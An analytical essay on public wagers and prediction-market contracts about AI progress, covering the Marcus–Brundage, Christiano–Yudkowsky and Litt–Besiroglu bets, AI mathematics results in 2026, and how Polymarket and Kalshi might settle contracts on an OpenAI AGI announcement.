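A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the bet, with wide discretion. The judges need not wait for an AI to perform every task, and can instead consider whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This protects Brundage if no company builds a system that writes obituaries. The judges must also decide what counts as "Oscar-caliber", which the rules do not define.

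#### The evidence by late 2026

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded this as correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task, which involves understanding a novel. That task is therefore one of Brundage's safer items, and Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of passing it before 2030. The film task is less certain, because a model must also follow images and sound and recognise what is funny.

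The biographies and legal briefs depend mostly on accuracy. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published in September, Marcus (2026) still mentions making things up first among AI's weaknesses. Fortune (2026) described an MIT study in which people with experience of the relevant jobs scored the work of 41 language models on more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks. In most cases the work met minimum standards but needed a person to make it good. The study did not test obituaries by *New York Times* standards, but it suggests that fluent drafts will not be enough.

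The closest evidence on the video-game task is EBR-bench, which the research group Epoch AI launched in July 2026 to measure whether a model improves at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in this way. This evidence is indirect because the bet requires only the basics of a video game. Newer models may also do better.

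Brundage has a stronger case on code. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay from early 2026, describes agents that wrote a browser and a C compiler, work that would take people weeks or months. But the agents did it "not perfectly" and from very exact specifications, while the bet requires bug-free code written from a plain description.

The literary tasks are harder to measure. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review of its author's own forecasts, considers whether AI can make a playable two-hour visual novel, a simple story game, from a one-paragraph prompt. The author thought this was probably possible, but suspected that people had done more than write one prompt to produce the published examples. The game only had to match the trashiest ones on sale, a much lower standard than a Pulitzer. Marcus still held that only people write prize-worthy novels.

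According to Taylor's collection, OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 on. On that schedule, a Nobel-calibre scientific result would come after the deadline. Marcus and two colleagues acknowledge in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. The judges would have to decide whether any such result is paradigm-shifting.

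Marcus and Brundage later made the proof task more precise. The AI must convert all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the proofs must rely on results already in formal libraries or reachable from them with little further reading. Metaculus forecasters gave the original task a 90% chance of being achieved before 2030, two years after the bet's deadline. Overall, the evidence favours Marcus, mainly because Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks. But more than a year remains, and the judges could accept a task as feasible before anyone has demonstrated it.

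### What an unanswered offer reveals

Before betting with Brundage, Marcus tried to bet with Elon Musk. In May 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five tasks, which The Next Web (2022) reprinted. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa joined the offer, and Marcus (2022) announced in *Fortune* that the stake was now $500,000. VentureBeat reported that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Long Bets, offered to help arrange the bet. Musk did not accept. The later bet with Brundage included four of the five tasks. It left out the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage did not want to bet on robots.

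In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Marcus described the larger offer in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk's latest forecast, from August 2026, is that AI will do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered another $1 million bet and again received no reply.

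Musk may believe his own forecasts even though he did not take the bets. If he does, the bets looked profitable, but the sums were tiny for him. To a person with $200 billion, $100,000 is the same share of wealth as five cents to a person with $100,000, and even $10 million corresponds to only $5. In a discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one commenter argued that a stake shows seriousness only in relation to the bettor's income. Readers of the Barnett–Besiroglu offer disagreed about how much $1,000 matters. One called it basically nothing, and another said it would have been nearly lifesaving for some people he knew. People who believe a forecast may therefore decline to bet on it because they can't afford to lose, or because they are so rich that the winnings aren't worth the effort.

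Accepting would also have given publicity to one of Musk's critics. Marcus's letter called Musk's forecasting record "spotty" and spoke of taking his money. The recipient of such a letter may expect years of hostile argument about the result, whatever he believes about AI. Offering a bet can also attract attention. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the writer Freddie deBoer wrote that a wager was the only way left to make people take scepticism seriously.

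Disputed wording is another innocent reason to decline a bet. Alexander's *Mantic Monday* post on the Musk challenge (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) said that nobody can agree on a definition of AGI, so people reinvent it whenever they discuss it. Musk could have expected AGI by 2029 under his own definition and still doubted that it would do three of Marcus's five tasks. One reader told Barnett and Besiroglu that an AGI might become dictator of every country on earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

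The odds of their offer were also a problem. The post they were answering gave only about a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years, but a believer needed a credence above 75% to take the 2030 version. The listed events were easier to achieve than dangerous AI, so a higher credence in them was reasonable, but not necessarily one that high. One reader roughly agreed with the original post but would not take the bet, which was consistent. Another pointed out that a winner who had set $1,500 aside for eight years would earn 33% on it, or less than 4% a year. A third asked what he would gain by winning if AGI arrived first.

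How much a refusal reveals about someone's sincerity depends on how often he accepts bets he believes in. Suppose an observer is 60% sure that Musk means what he says. If Musk would ignore 95% of such offers when sincere and 99% when not, his silence lowers the observer's confidence only to 59%. If someone else would ignore only 20% of them when sincere and 90% when not, his silence would lower it from 60% to 25%.

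A whole community's silence about a bet is a little more informative than one person's, but it too has several explanations. After Barnett conceded, a reader wondered whether the shortage of takers meant that what LessWrong's members said about timelines differed from what they believed. Barnett thought instead that few people had examined the benchmarks closely enough to see how weak they were.

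### Whether a lost benchmark bet means shorter timelines

Another reader argued that Barnett should now accept the original claim and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett refused, saying that if AGI meant very high scores on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. For AI that radically transforms human life, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, defines that transformation as world output growing by more than 30% in a year, or something equally significant. Besides the bet, his reasons for the change included his own experience with ChatGPT and a new estimate of how quickly companies could increase their training budgets.

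His refusal was reasonable if he had expected slow progress but mistakenly chosen easy benchmarks. Suppose someone gives short timelines a 30% chance, and thinks the chance that at least two of the seven events happen is 95% if timelines are short and 50% if they are long. When two events happen, their credence in short timelines rises to 45%. But if a closer look at the benchmarks shows that two successes were 85% likely even on long timelines, it rises only to 32%. Barnett's review of his own list supports a figure nearer 32%.

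Benchmarks and timelines are still connected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark gains, though it also noted that someone can expect rapid gains and still have long timelines. One of Barnett's critics thought that solving any of the listed tasks properly so soon after the rise of modern neural networks would be strong evidence that AGI was near. That argument applies better to the Olympiad problems than to a multiple-choice exam.

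The economic transformation has not followed the benchmarks so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on a test of professional work, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the economic effects as muted. It attributes this to benchmarks favouring clean tasks with clear answers, whereas real jobs are full of vague ones. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed only about one task in four on a UC Berkeley benchmark built from professionals' actual assignments. However, economic growth is a poor check on the original LessWrong post, which was about danger. Barnett himself thought that AI could become general and dangerous well before it sped up growth, and the post's seven years do not end until 2029.

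*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a later discussion in which Barnett expected American economic growth to exceed 5% a year by about 2035 to 2040. This is a much lower bar than 30% growth worldwide, so the earlier date does not by itself show that he had changed his mind again. His colleague Ege Erdil had seen AI pass the same benchmarks but put the 5% milestone at about 2055 to 2060, because AI had made slow progress on common sense, physical work and acting independently.

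## Bets on mathematics: Christiano and Yudkowsky, Litt and Besiroglu

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made a separate bet on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (one of the seven events on Barnett and Besiroglu's list), a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects AI to advance fairly gradually, speeding up the economy for some years before it surpasses people at everything. Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, thinks AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability in a short time, which people in the field call a hard takeoff. In November 2021 they looked for an event in the next few years to which they gave different probabilities, and settled on the Olympiad.

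Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. They bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI developers. They left out the Grand Challenge's requirement that developers publish the AI before the first day of the exam, which Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure and, after they exchanged emails, treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

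Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, with exceptions for certain combinations of topics. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this. Yudkowsky would get no credit for a silver medal, so the bet was unaffected when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver level in 2024.

### The results of July 2025

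Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced on 19 July that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. The model had worked on the 2025 problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and written its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade them. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for its model, whose answers the Olympiad's coordinators had graded. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold that year. Both failed on problem 6, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule, so the event he had put at 4% did not happen.

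The results met the main conditions. The Grand Challenge asked for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reported that Christiano would concede whichever language the AI used. The deadline had also caused confusion because Yudkowsky once spoke of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which would have included a system finished that December. In a reply on Manifold, Christiano said he had forecast an AI built before the exam. Two gold-level results came within days of the exam, so the difference no longer mattered, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

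### Scoring the two forecasts

The logarithmic scoring rule gives scores in bits when it uses base-2 logarithms. A forecaster who leads by one bit gave the outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster did.

| | Credence | Score if an AI reaches gold | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | −2.64 | −0.25 |
| Christiano | 8% | −3.64 | −0.12 |
| Yudkowsky's lead | | 1.00 | −0.13 |

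Yudkowsky therefore gained one bit on Christiano. If no AI had reached gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit, so he would have needed seven or eight such gains to make up for one loss. Both men had thought gold unlikely. A reader who put it at 30% in the comments under Christiano's post beat Yudkowsky by 0.91 bits, a margin almost as large as Yudkowsky's lead over Christiano.

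The score has an equivalent in betting. Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky each start with 1,000 points and size their bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their holdings, a policy known as Kelly betting. They would agree on a price of 12%, with Yudkowsky staking about 45 points against Christiano's 333. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky would hold 1,333 points and Christiano 667, a ratio of two to one. That bet would have shown only that 12% lay between their probabilities. They revealed more by publishing the probabilities, though neither would have lost anything by misstating his view.

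### What one bit says about the larger dispute

An observer who gave the two men equal weight before the Olympiad and took the score at face value would raise Yudkowsky's weight from 50% to 67%. Christiano first suggested an update of this kind, then moved it to a footnote when a reader objected. He agreed that it was unreasonable as advice, because the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and neither man had particularly careful views on theorem proving.

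The medal is evidence for one theory of AI progress over another only to the extent that it was more likely under that theory. If it was 13% likely under abrupt progress and 11% likely under gradual progress, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should raise their probability of abrupt progress only to 54%. Christiano gave reasons to think the gap was that small. Few people had invested in theorem proving, it had little economic value, and there was almost no past trend to extend. His view that progress is gradual concerns crowded, profitable fields, so it implied little about theorem proving.

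Even so, he wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and in a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about a 6% chance if it was not. By the same figures, four years without a gold medal would have lowered his 25% only to about 24%. He also said that losing the bet would suggest his error bars were too narrow, which would somewhat favour Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

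Yudkowsky emphasised that he and Christiano had arrived at the Olympiad by setting aside the disagreements that no one could settle in time. He had first named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a $10 trillion training run and a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. Those events bear much more directly on whether progress will be gradual, but a bet on them could hardly pay Yudkowsky before the catastrophe he expects. When the medal came, one reader admitted to losing track of which views about AI had produced the disagreement.

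People once expected more from an AI winning Olympiad gold. In *Grant Sanderson*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could do so would be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks Sanderson was right.

### A paper worthy of the *Annals*

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, saw a large gap between the Olympiad and research. In a comment that Willison reprinted in July 2025, he noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He had already bet on how long AI would take to close that gap.

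In March 2025 Litt started a thread on X mocking exaggerated claims about AI, and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a wager. Three years after betting against rapid progress on benchmarks, Besiroglu was now on the side of the machines. He staked $250 against Litt's $750. The terms, as Besiroglu (2025) set them out in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, were these:

- By March 2030, the best AI models can produce papers in number theory as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, published in 2025.
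- The AI does original research without detailed mathematical guidance.
- Each paper costs at most $100,000 in computing, a rough estimate of what a top mathematician's paper costs.
- Litt decides who has won.

The break-even probability is 250/1,000, or 25%. In The World's *AI is rapidly changing math* (2026), the interviewer told Litt that he had predicted "only a 25% chance" of losing. The odds don't establish that figure, because they are also consistent with 20% or 2%. At the time of the bet, Litt called it "quite unlikely" that an AI would produce such a paper on its own.

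Litt changed his mind within a year. In an interview on Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt*, he said that models had not really solved problems that require creativity. By February 2026 he was writing, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded in early August, three and a half years before the deadline. He told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that the event "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon.

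Conceding cost Litt little. If he had waited, he would have kept some chance of winning $250 instead of losing $750. With a 95% probability of losing, that chance was worth $50, and by giving it up he avoided more years of judging his own bet. So the concession is good evidence of what he believed in August 2026, but it does not show that any AI had met the terms.

### AI mathematics in autumn 2026

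Litt conceded days after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) announced results from an unreleased model, Astra, on long-standing open problems. The company chose which results to publish, but outside mathematicians were still impressed. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, called the results "big news", according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026).

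Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, objected that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. He also reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, had used a model already on sale to reproduce about half the results within a day, as well as he could from OpenAI's sparse account. Marcus took this as a sign that Astra was no great leap. For Litt's bet, though, the replication is evidence of AI's mathematical ability, since it suggests that more than one company's model could produce such results. It is weaker evidence than a first discovery because Alpöge knew before he started that a solution was within reach.

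An earlier OpenAI result has been checked more thoroughly. In May 2026 one of the company's models disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals* without hesitation. Within a week another company, Logical Intelligence, had translated the whole paper into Lean. A mathematician quoted by skybrian in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* examined the translation with a colleague. The disproof is the closest published match to the quality Besiroglu had bet on, but it is a single paper and the conjecture is about geometry.

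OpenAI then made larger claims, announcing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow in September and releasing more than 700 results together in October. A Lean proof can pass the computer's check and still fail to prove the intended result if it relies on an unusual assumption or states a slightly different theorem. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that mathematicians found such flaws in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs. Until others have checked the October results, the total is OpenAI's own count.

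On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that the groups had run several proof-checking programs, and that a false step would get through only if all of them had undetected bugs. This makes the result much better supported than a company's announcement, although nobody has yet written a version that people can read.

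In 2025 Litt said that an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis autonomously should be enough for Besiroglu to win, even without a series of good papers. Alpöge's proof probably doesn't qualify, because he worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose the direction, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

Litt lost a second bet over it. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that in December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Litt at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and won $200. Litt's acceptance shows at most that he thought a proof by then was less than 50% likely. It may not show even that, because Mowshowitz thinks Litt could easily have hedged. If a prediction market had offered contracts at 5 cents that paid $1 for a proof by then, Litt could have bought 400 of them for $20 and made $180 whether or not a proof appeared.

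Few forecasters expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, the Metaculus forecast was still 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerous AI, meaning the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Understanding AI takes this argument seriously but allows that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so the same models could still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding. The proof alone doesn't show which view is right, because success in mathematics, where results are easiest to check, is expected under both.

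### Why quality is harder to judge than a medal

An Olympiad has six problems, a marking scheme and a published cutoff, and its graders, unlike journal referees, don't have to judge whether a problem was worth solving. A proof can be correct and new but too minor for the *Annals*, and Lean can't check whether a result is important. Even correctness can be hard to establish when research is written in ordinary language. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians challenged AI companies to prove ten unpublished results, and Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that experts disagreed about whether one of Google DeepMind's six apparent successes was valid.

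Mathematicians also differ about what makes a proof valuable. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof. It also cites a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who judged mathematicians' success by whether they help people think more clearly. By that standard, a 17-million-line proof that nobody understands might be worth less than a good *Annals* paper, even though it settles a question that every number theorist wanted answered.

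The cost limit is also hard to apply, because Litt and Besiroglu meant a repeatable ability and not one lucky paper. Suppose a company spends $20,000 of computing on each of 100 problems and solves ten. Each successful attempt was well within the budget, but the ten results cost $200,000 apiece when the failures are included. A judge would need the missing figure that Marcus complained about, as well as a full record of what people told the model, which outsiders rarely have.

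Litt expected some of these problems and said that in an unclear case he would lean towards Besiroglu. His larger mistake, as he described it to Be Giant, was to assume that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other. The models were superhuman in some ways, such as their knowledge of the literature, and those strengths made up for skills they lacked. Their strong work covers what he called "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

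This weakens an argument that one trader made on Besiroglu's Manifold page. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each an AI could match its annual output for $4 million, and produce a hundred times as much for $400 million. The trader guessed that this larger output would be worth more than everything human mathematicians do in a year, and that a company able to buy it could speed up AI research in the same way. By this reasoning, a win for Besiroglu would mean that a singularity, or runaway improvement in AI, was under way by 2030. The argument assumes that the hundredth batch of papers would be as varied and useful as the first. If the models can write only certain kinds of paper, they may run out of suitable problems long before the $400 million is spent.

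## Exchange contracts on the announcement of AGI

Litt could concede early because he knew his opponent and judged the bet himself. Traders on a prediction market, an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, are usually strangers. They can't concede out of goodwill or rewrite the terms together, as Marcus and Brundage did with their hand-written criteria, so they need an event that an outsider can check. Two of the largest exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, offer contracts on whether a company will announce AGI, which is easier to check than whether AGI exists.

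### How a contract trades

A yes/no contract usually pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Adams (2026) explains in *It's Not On The House* that traders bet against one another, not the exchange. Suppose one trader buys Yes on OpenAI announcing AGI for 13 cents and another buys No for 87 cents. Together they put up the dollar that one of them will collect, so neither has to trust the other to pay. If both hold their shares until the contract settles, the break-even probability is 13%.

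However, traders can sell their contracts at any time before the result, according to *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a copy of Polymarket's page from May 2026. Someone who thinks an announcement very unlikely might still buy Yes because she expects excitement about a new model to push the price up next month. Her purchase then reveals little about how likely she thinks an announcement is, because it is based on what she expects other traders to do.

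Traders also can't buy or sell at the displayed percentage. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed an 18% chance that the company would be worth between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion. Yes cost 21 cents and No cost 85 cents. Buying No at 85 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 15 cents, and 18% is the midpoint between 15 and 21. A trader who put the probability between 15% and 21% had no reason to buy either side.

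### Three rules about an announcement

Polymarket opened its contract on OpenAI on 28 October 2025. According to the rule reproduced on Struct, a site that copies Polymarket's trading data, Yes pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created an AGI. The main source for settling the contract is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but a "consensus of credible reporting" also counts.

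Kalshi's contract on OpenAI has a shorter rule and several deadlines. Yes pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI by the chosen date, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that relays Kalshi's contracts. OpenAI is the only source for the outcome.

Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI has the strictest wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the announcement must be official and state explicitly that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. The company can be private, but at least two of the business news sources on Kalshi's list must have covered it.

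None of these rules defines AGI or includes a test for it. Yes would pay if OpenAI announced AGI, even if the model were mediocre, and No would pay if OpenAI built a machine that could do every intellectual job but didn't announce it as AGI. One advantage over a bet on AGI itself is that the simple break-even rule applies, because an announcement alone probably won't change the value of money.

### Prices and the money behind them

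The table shows the price of Yes in cents on several dates in 2026. The Polymarket prices come from Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. The Kalshi prices come from Solflare's two pages.

| Contract | Date | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | 27 April | 16 | – | – | – | – |
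| Polymarket, OpenAI | 3 June | 12 | – | – | – | – |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | 3 April | 15 | 26 | – | 44 | – |
| Kalshi, any company | 8 June | – | – | 64 | 71 | 73 |

An announcement by OpenAI that met the strict rule would satisfy both Kalshi contracts, so the contract on any company should have a higher price than the one on OpenAI. For announcements before 2030, the difference is 27 cents. If both prices came from the same day, that difference would be roughly the chance that some other company announces AGI and OpenAI does not. But the prices are from two months apart, and prices may have risen generally in between.

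The prices for the later deadlines are odd. They imply a 7% chance that the first announcement comes in 2029 and only a 2% chance that it comes in 2030. If no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, the implied chance that one will do so that year is 19%, but if none has by the start of 2030, the implied chance for that year is only 7%. It is hard to see why the chance would fall so sharply. More likely, few people trade the longest contract and nobody has corrected its price.

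The price of the contract with the 2026 deadline hardly moved for months. The Information reported in late 2025 that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. If an announcement was equally likely in every month, a price of 13 cents in January should have fallen to about 8 cents by June because less time was left. On 3 June it was 12 cents. Either traders had come to think an announcement was more likely in any given month, or too few were paying attention to lower the price.

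There was little trading. By 11 June, Struct's page showed a total volume of $78,000 from 504 traders since the contract opened, and about $9,100 in liquidity, the money available to trade against. The 25 most recent entries covered six days and totalled less than $300, and the largest was $104. On one day in May, trades on Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* came to $10. By comparison, $3.15 million had been traded on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of June. Volume counts a share again each time someone resells it, so it does not measure open interest, the money still at stake.

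In a January 2026 post, Astral Codex Ten argued that several thousand people with $6 million invested in a question about Iran's leadership had probably found the most accurate probability possible with existing knowledge. The argument is plausible for a market of that size, but it does not apply to one where a person with a few thousand dollars could move the price a long way.

Polymarket had run a contract with the same wording for 2025. It attracted more interest, with $358,000 in volume and 1,000 traders. Yes shares ended at a tenth of a cent.

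### The cost of locked-up money

A price can also stay wrong because correcting it ties up money. To profit from an overpriced Yes, a trader has to buy No and usually wait until the deadline for her dollar. If she could have earned interest at a rate *r* elsewhere, and the contract has *T* years to run, then a No share is worth to her only

(1 − p)/(1 + r)^T,

where *p* is her credence that the event will happen.

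Suppose a trader thinks a contract with three and a half years to run has a 2% chance of resolving Yes, and she can earn 4% a year in interest elsewhere. A No share is worth 0.98/1.04^3.5 dollars to her, or 85.4 cents. She will not buy No for more than that, so Yes can trade as high as 14.6 cents without giving her a reason to bet against it. A reader of the exchange's page would see a probability of nearly 15%, seven times her own.

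A Yes share is worth only 1.7 cents to her, so she would buy one only if the price fell below that. Between 1.7 and 14.6 cents she buys neither Yes nor No. The cost of waiting explains why sceptics don't bet against Yes at 14 cents, but not how the price got there. Somebody must have paid 14 cents for Yes, either out of enthusiasm or because they believed an announcement was likely.

The effect applies to both sides when the price is near 50 cents. Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2030 was priced at 44 cents with almost four years to run. If traders earned nothing on their stakes, anyone with a credence from 35% to 51% would have had no reason to trade at that price.

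An exchange can narrow this range by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, while Polymarket has paid interest only on selected contracts. If the exchange pays 3% and the trader could earn 4% elsewhere, she gives up only one percentage point a year. In the first example, the highest price at which she would not trade falls from 14.6 to 5.4 cents, and the range around 44 cents shrinks to between 42% and 46%. Interest therefore makes Kalshi's long-dated prices more informative, as long as the rate stays close to what traders could earn elsewhere.

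Waiting for Polymarket's 2026 contract to settle would have cost little in lost interest. On 3 June, with 211 days left, a trader who put the probability at 2% should have bought No whenever Yes was above about 4 cents, and Yes was at 12 cents. By that estimate, $880 spent on No would return $980 on average, a gain of $100, compared with about $20 in interest. If most informed people did put the probability at 2%, the most likely reason for the price is that hardly anyone with money to spare thought a $100 gain was worth the trouble.

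### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, to reporters, closing the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him on whether OpenAI had reached AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

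Brockman hedged in several other ways. Fortune (2026) reported his view that AGI had come in bits and pieces and not in one big moment, as he had once predicted. He thought it "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI if people wanted to. A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, which was roughly the question Polymarket's traders had bet on. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, summarized the answer as "Yes-ish".

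Brockman had in mind OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Those payments were previously set to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that the companies changed the deal on 27 April 2026, so that the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The 2023 version reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit.

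Under the old terms, a successful declaration of AGI could have saved OpenAI a great deal of money, but a careless one could have started a dispute with Microsoft over whether OpenAI had met the test. The new terms removed both possibilities, so OpenAI has less reason to make a formal declaration, and its executives can talk about AGI more freely. Brockman's answer fits this, since he gave his opinion and then pointed out that the word had no contractual force.

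Tech Trenches emphasizes that 129 days passed between the new deal and the briefing, and that OpenAI did not publish Astra's score on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. The timing is weak evidence of a plan, because OpenAI would have wanted to praise a new flagship model anyway. The Polymarket price is also weak evidence. It fell from 16 cents on the day of the change to 12 cents on 3 June, but the passing of time alone would explain about half of that drop, and a few small trades could explain the rest.

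#### Whether the statement counts

There is a respectable case for Yes under Polymarket's rule. The president of OpenAI is surely an official representative, he was speaking at an official briefing, and he said he thought the company had reached AGI. Some of the press took him at his word, and the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) could be cited as credible reporting of an announcement.

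The case for No is stronger. Brockman said "for me personally", invited his audience to judge for themselves, and avoided saying yes when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Someone announcing that a company has created something doesn't normally let listeners decide whether it has. The case for Yes is even weaker on Kalshi. Its contract on OpenAI requires an announcement by the company and does not mention representatives or press reports. Its contract covering any company requires an explicit statement, and neither "we're there" nor "AGI era" is an explicit claim that OpenAI has achieved AGI.

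Slightly different wording could have reversed the result. The Manifold question *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* counted a claim by any top OpenAI executive and gave Brockman as an example. If it had covered 2026, his remarks would probably have counted.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He credited Astra, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). His post satisfies none of the three rules, because he does not represent OpenAI and did not claim that Nvidia had built an AGI. He had come closer in March, when a podcaster asked him about AI that could start and run a successful technology company and he answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", Sherwood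 News reported. But "we" presumably meant the industry or humanity, and he added that the company might go out of business soon afterwards.

The day after Huang's post, the financial news site Benzinga published *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), with a headline that advertised crypto bettors' views on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. This suggests that Polymarket had not paid out four days after Brockman spoke. Neither exchange is known to have ruled on his words. A plainer statement from OpenAI before the end of December would settle the question for Polymarket's traders, whatever Brockman meant.

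Traders who dispute the result on Polymarket will take it to UMA, a system in which somebody proposes an outcome and the holders of a digital token vote if others challenge it. *When prediction markets fail*, an essay from the investment firm a16z crypto, describes a case in which traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit to an event. He appeared in what the BBC and others called a suit, and the contract first resolved to Yes, but the token holders reversed it. Traders who bought Yes on AGI may therefore lose even if press reports support them.

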